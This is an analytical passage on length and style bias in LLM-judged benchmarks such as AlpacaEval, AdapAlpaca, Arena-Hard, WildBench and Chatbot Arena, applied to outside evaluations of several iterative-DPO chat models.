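Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges don't reward length itself. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers correctness, consistency and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

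In one experiment, researchers pasted each GPT-4 answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The judge preferred the original answer to both the repeated version and a version padded with unrelated details. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 for more detail, its win rate rose.

One objection to the LC win rate is that it tries to remove the effect of length after the judge has already compared answers of different lengths. The AdapAlpaca benchmark addresses this by making the lengths similar beforehand. GPT-4 Preview wrote five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the baseline from the same band.

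To test this, Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work with language models to compare answers. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 Preview under three prompts, the last of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt | Human votes, usual baseline | Raw | LC | Human votes, length-matched baseline | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
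| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality prompt | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

AdapAlpaca's win rates are within about a point of human votes on length-matched answers, while LC win rates differ from human votes on the usual baseline by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is unreliable, but this test is unfair because the LC win rate estimates the result for answers of equal length, and people voting on the usual baseline compare answers of different lengths.

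The length-matched votes are a better standard. The LC win rate differs from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and the raw win rate by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3. Length control brings all three scores closer to human judgment, but not as close as AdapAlpaca does.

Length control works much less well on very short answers from weaker models. For concise answers from Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, the LC win rates are 25.7% and 31.0%, but the win rates in length-matched human votes are only 7.2% and 8.6%. The regression apparently raises these models' scores too much for brevity.

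The same problem could distort the gains from DPO, which often starts from a model with short answers. Hu and colleagues tested Ai2's Tulu 2 models before and after offline DPO, which made their answers about 40% longer. On AdapAlpaca, the 7B, 13B and 70B models kept 68%, 79% and 84% of their raw gains. For the 13B model, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that the raw win rate rose from 5.1% to 11.5% and the LC win rate from 10.0% to 13.7%, so the LC gain was only 58% of the raw gain.

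The trained 13B model scores about the same under both corrections, with 13.2% on AdapAlpaca and 13.7% with length control. The starting model's scores differ more, at 8.1% and 10.0%. If length control also scores the short answers of OpenChat and Mistral-7B-Instruct too highly, then Storm-7B and Snorkel's model kept somewhat more than 87% and 60% of their gains, respectively.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AdapAlpaca can lower an answer's quality by forcing it to a set length, still uses GPT-4 as both baseline and judge, and doesn't correct for formatting. The longest band looks especially doubtful because its 800-to-1,000-word answers had a lower raw win rate against GPT-4's usual answers than the 600-to-800-word ones did (67.0% versus 71.2%). A very long-winded model would therefore face a weaker baseline.

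Their results also suggest that the recipes' reward models respond to some of the same things as the judge. All ten reward models they tested scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest and its concise answers lowest. RLHFlow's, for example, gave average rewards of 2.7 to the detailed answers, 1.8 to the usual ones and −1.4 to the concise ones. Some of this preference may be for useful information, which a length correction shouldn't remove entirely.

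### Why LC win rates are still useful

Despite these doubts, the LC win rate is clearly better than the raw one for judging models whose answers have grown longer. Hu and colleagues' data support this. GPT-4 Preview's raw win rate against its usual answers rose from 20.7% in the shortest band to 71.2% in the 600-to-800-word band, while its LC win rate rose only from 43.8% to 54.3%. Length control failed only in the longest band, where the LC win rate fell to 36.2%. None of the final models in the three recipes wrote answers nearly that long on average, although the version of Storm-7B without a length penalty did.

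Dubois and colleagues tested their length-control method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt. They don't claim that it fixes the judge's other biases.

The correction also works on the judge's existing verdicts, so Dubois and colleagues could rescore Snorkel's January entry and more than 120 others without rerunning any models. AdapAlpaca needs new comparisons for every model, and OpenAI has since retired the judge needed to make them.

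## What did tests run by others show?

Outside tests of these models varied in independence. LMSYS and several research teams ran their own tests but kept GPT-4 as the judge. Hugging Face ran tests that a program can score without a judge. No one appears to have published human votes on any of the released models.

The table lists scores from outside tests of the released checkpoints, all from 2024. The starting model is the model as it was before the team's own DPO training.

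| Checkpoint | Test | Tester | What decided the result | Date | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Arena-Hard v0.1 | LMSYS | GPT-4 Preview | April 2024 | 12.6 | 20.7 |
| Snorkel | MT-Bench | Probably Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2024 | 7.51 | 7.58 |
| Snorkel | Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | Hugging Face | Answer key | 2024 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| RLHFlow | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 Preview | 2024 | 9.1% | 31.7% |
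| RLHFlow | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 Preview | 2024 | 9.4 | 23.1 |
| RLHFlow | Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | Hugging Face | Answer key or program | June 2024 | Not given | 20.0 |
| Storm-7B | Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | Hugging Face | Answer key or program | July 2024 | Not given | 19.7 |

The RLHFlow rows are for the team's own unofficial checkpoint and may not apply to Salesforce's release.

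Later papers mostly repeat the same measurements of Snorkel's model, so their agreement adds less independent evidence than it seems to. The academic scores that Wu and colleagues give for the model match the leaderboard scores on Snorkel AI's model card to two decimal places, and their Arena-Hard score is the one from LMSYS. *S-SPPO* repeats the same Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval figures in 2026.

The MT-Bench gain is negligible. *S-SPPO* reports scores of 7.83 for the first turn and 7.33 for the second, compared with 7.78 and 7.25 for the starting model.

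### Snorkel's gain on Arena-Hard

The Arena-Hard result is the best outside evidence for Snorkel's recipe. The trained model's confidence interval runs from 18.5 to 22.2, and that of its starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 11.0 to 13.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Under the Bradley-Terry model used to compute the scores, the gain of 8.1 points means the trained model would beat its starting model in about 64% of comparisons. Randomness in the judge hardly matters here, since scores ranged only from 22.75 to 23.05 when LMSYS had GPT-4 Preview judge the same GPT-3.5 Turbo version three times.

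Length explains little of this gain. Snorkel's training made answers to AlpacaEval's prompts 63% longer, but it made answers on Arena-Hard only 4% longer, raising the average from 541 tokens to 564. The starting model probably already wrote long answers to difficult requests.

In the LMSYS experiment with system prompts, asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for detail added 93 tokens and 6.7 points. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, Snorkel's 23 extra tokens would account for about 1.6 of the 8.1 points. Snorkel's lead over the one-round DPO model of Meng and colleagues on this benchmark (20.7 against 16.3) is therefore harder to attribute to length than the AlpacaEval answers suggested. Formatting could still have contributed.

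Snorkel's best-of-16 entry ranked second on AlpacaEval in January 2024, but its plain model ranked 23rd of 36 on Arena-Hard in April, level with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ahead of the much larger Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which scored 15.0.

The judge was again GPT-4 Preview, so this test can't rule out that the model had learned GPT-4's preferences through PairRM. LMSYS also had Claude 3 Opus judge nine models, but not Snorkel's. The most closely related model in that group was Starling-LM-7B-beta, which shares a reward model with Storm-7B. Starling scored 23.0 with GPT-4 Preview as judge and 45.0 with Claude.

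Claude gave most models higher scores than GPT-4 did, but Starling gained more than any of the three Claude models. That counts against the idea that training on GPT-4's preferences raises scores only when GPT-4 is the judge, though not conclusively, because the two judges may share some biases. Claude rewarded detail even more strongly than GPT-4 did, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 12.8 points when a system prompt asked that model for detail.

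### Tests that need no judge

Snorkel's model scored slightly higher on average than its starting model on the six academic tests in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It solved about 68 fewer problems on GSM8K, but its average on the other five tests rose from 70.5 to 72.2.

One of those five, TruthfulQA, relates to factual accuracy. Snorkel's model scored 70.9 on it, and Zhang and colleagues measured 67.5 for its starting model in a separate evaluation. On ARC, Snorkel's model scored 66.0, and they measured 63.4 for the starting model. These comparisons are approximate because the set-ups may differ. The two sources' GSM8K scores for the same starting model differ by 1.5 points.

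Even a real gain on TruthfulQA would be narrow evidence, because the leaderboard's version measures how much probability a model gives to the true statements in a list of options. It doesn't check the facts in the long answers a chat model writes, and longer answers leave more room for mistakes.

Hugging Face later replaced these tests with six harder ones. Its automated account posted results for RLHFlow's checkpoint on June 28, 2024, in *Adding Evaluation Results*, and added results to Liu and colleagues' model card for Storm-7B on July 18.

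| Test | Content | RLHFlow | Storm-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 53.3 | 34.2 |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks, many of them reasoning | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard competition problems | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 5.1 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in many subjects | 25.1 | 23.6 |
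| Average | | 20.0 | 19.7 |

The leaderboard rescales the multiple-choice scores so that random guessing gets zero, which makes them lower than the percentage of correct answers. GPQA offers four options per question, so RLHFlow's 4.5 corresponds to about 28% correct and Storm-7B's 7.7 to about 31%, both still close to the 25% expected from guessing.

RLHFlow's zero in mathematics is probably an artifact. The leaderboard requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a model that writes its answers in another format can fail every problem. In the developers' own test, the model scored 80.7% on GSM8K, according to *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*. GSM8K's school problems are much easier than the leaderboard's competition problems, but a model that solves four-fifths of them should get at least some competition problems right. Without the mathematics test, RLHFlow averages 23.6 and Storm-7B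 22.5.

IFEval is the most relevant of the six because AlpacaEval is also meant to measure how well models follow instructions. Its prompts contain requirements such as including a certain keyword or using a certain format, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. According to Hugging Face, the score depends on adherence to the format, not on the content. It is the average of the share of individual instructions that the model follows and the share of prompts on which it follows all of them.

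Storm-7B's IFEval score of 34.2 is low for a model that had tied with GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval. A judge model can rate an answer higher because it is helpful overall, even if it misses a stated requirement, whereas IFEval scores only whether the answer meets such requirements. A high win rate on AlpacaEval therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them reliably.

The results on Liu and colleagues' model card don't show whether DPO made Storm-7B worse at following strict instructions. They include no score for OpenChat-3.5-0106, the model Storm-7B was trained from, so the weakness may have been there already. They also don't show whether Hugging Face put the prompts into the model's own chat format, which can change a score considerably. RLHFlow's results have the same two gaps.

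Neither version of the leaderboard has a dedicated safety test. That matters most for Snorkel's model, because Snorkel AI warned that the model has no moderation mechanisms.

### A related recipe on WildBench

*WildBench* (2024) is a benchmark of challenging requests from real users, with a language model grading the responses. Its September 1, 2024 leaderboard includes the Llama-3 version of SELM, which used PairRM and three rounds of training, as Snorkel's recipe did. It also includes two SimPO models that Meng and colleagues trained from the same Llama model in one round each. The first was trained on labels from PairRM, and the second, v0.2, on labels from ArmoRM.

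| Model | Rounds | Overall score | Creative tasks | Code | Math | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 29.2 | 43.6 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 2,975 |
| SELM | 3 | 35.3 | 51.1 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 2,913 |
| SimPO | 1 | 37.0 | 50.6 | 31.8 | 24.0 | 2,541 |
| SimPO v0.2 | 1 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 2,533 |

SELM improved in every category shown, and its answers became slightly shorter. This is good evidence that training with PairRM's labels can improve results outside AlpacaEval without making answers longer, though part of the gain may come from SELM's extra exploration term.

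On WildBench, one round of SimPO did slightly better than three rounds of SELM, which fits the earlier comparisons where extra rounds helped little. More surprisingly, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM made no visible difference to SimPO's WildBench results. The same change had raised the LC win rate on AlpacaEval for every loss that Meng and colleagues tried. Either some of that improvement was specific to AlpacaEval, or the other settings they changed at the same time offset it on WildBench.

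### Did people vote on these models?

Snorkel's model probably never received human votes on Chatbot Arena, the obvious place to collect them. In April 2024, LMSYS compared benchmarks with human preferences using the 20 highest-ranked Arena models that also had AlpacaEval entries. Snorkel's model had an AlpacaEval entry but isn't among the 20, which include models as weak as Llama-2-70B-Chat, with an Arena-Hard score of 11.6. Snorkel's model scored 20.7, so it seems unlikely that it received votes and ranked below all 20. RLHFlow's model and Storm-7B came out after LMSYS compiled the list, and neither team reported Arena votes.

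RLHFlow did use human evaluation when choosing its final checkpoint, but published no results from it.

We therefore don't know whether people would prefer these models to the ones they started from, or by how much. The high correlation between the automatic benchmarks and Chatbot Arena is only a partial substitute, because it measures how closely a judge's ranking matches people's across a broad group of models, most of them from large companies. A model that has learned from the judge's preferences may rank higher with the judge than with people, and a few such models would barely lower the correlation. At least two of the 20 models, Starling-LM-7B-alpha and Tulu-2-DPO-70B, had learned from GPT-4's preferences, but LMSYS doesn't report the agreement for them separately.

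The weights are still public, so anyone could run a direct test fairly cheaply. About 1,000 blind votes comparing a trained model with its starting model would give a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

### How Chatbot Arena treated open models

An open model's rank could have been misleading even when it was based on Arena votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

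Part of this imbalance reflects the number of models in each group. If the remaining 119 models were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 0.52% of the data, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open one. The differences between individual developers were larger. From January to March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

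The Arena also dropped open models more often. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open. Dropping models can distort the ranking, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that comparisons link all the models and that the sampling is unbiased. If a model is dropped early, its rating is based on old opponents and prompts.

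Some companies could also test several versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena before releasing Llama 4, while Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs. To see how much selection alone can add, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still benefit from it.

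The same effect can inflate AlpacaEval scores, since a developer can test many checkpoints and report only the best. RLHFlow instead chose to release a lower-scoring checkpoint, one of the few documented cases of a developer doing so.

Singh and colleagues had a stake in the subject, since several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's open models less often than proprietary ones. They disclose this, and most of their figures come from counts that others could check. Their data can't show how the Arena treated models it never listed, which probably include the iterative DPO models.

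In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. A high Arena-Hard score can therefore reflect familiarity with the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask. This is less of a concern for Snorkel's gain because the chat model was trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, although PairRM had learned from some Arena votes.

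### What style control adds

People also favor long and heavily formatted answers, so human votes alone wouldn't fully answer the question. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which estimates how the Arena ranking would look without the effects of length and formatting. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

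Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, not DPO's $\beta$. The features $f_k$ are an answer's length in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists it contains. The regression estimates how strongly each feature affects votes, and the ranking uses only the model strengths.

Dividing by the sum makes the length difference relative. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this scale, but answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02. AlpacaEval's correction would treat both differences as 20 tokens. AlpacaEval also fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while style control uses the same coefficients for all of them.

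Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z_k$ is a standard deviation, a model whose answer is one unit longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer.

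The correction changed some models' rankings substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and GPT-4 Preview, the judge in AlpacaEval, rose from 16th to 11th.

This means that winning human votes wouldn't prove that a model tuned to please a judge gave answers with better content. Arena visitors might have rewarded the extra length and formatting in RLHFlow's answers for the same reasons GPT-4 did. A gain that held up with human voters and after style control would be much stronger evidence, because it wouldn't depend on GPT-4's preferences or on the measured features of style.

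Even with style control, the result wouldn't be conclusive, because the method can't correct for qualities it doesn't measure, such as a confident or flattering tone. It can also overcorrect. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomized trials to measure the effect of style directly.
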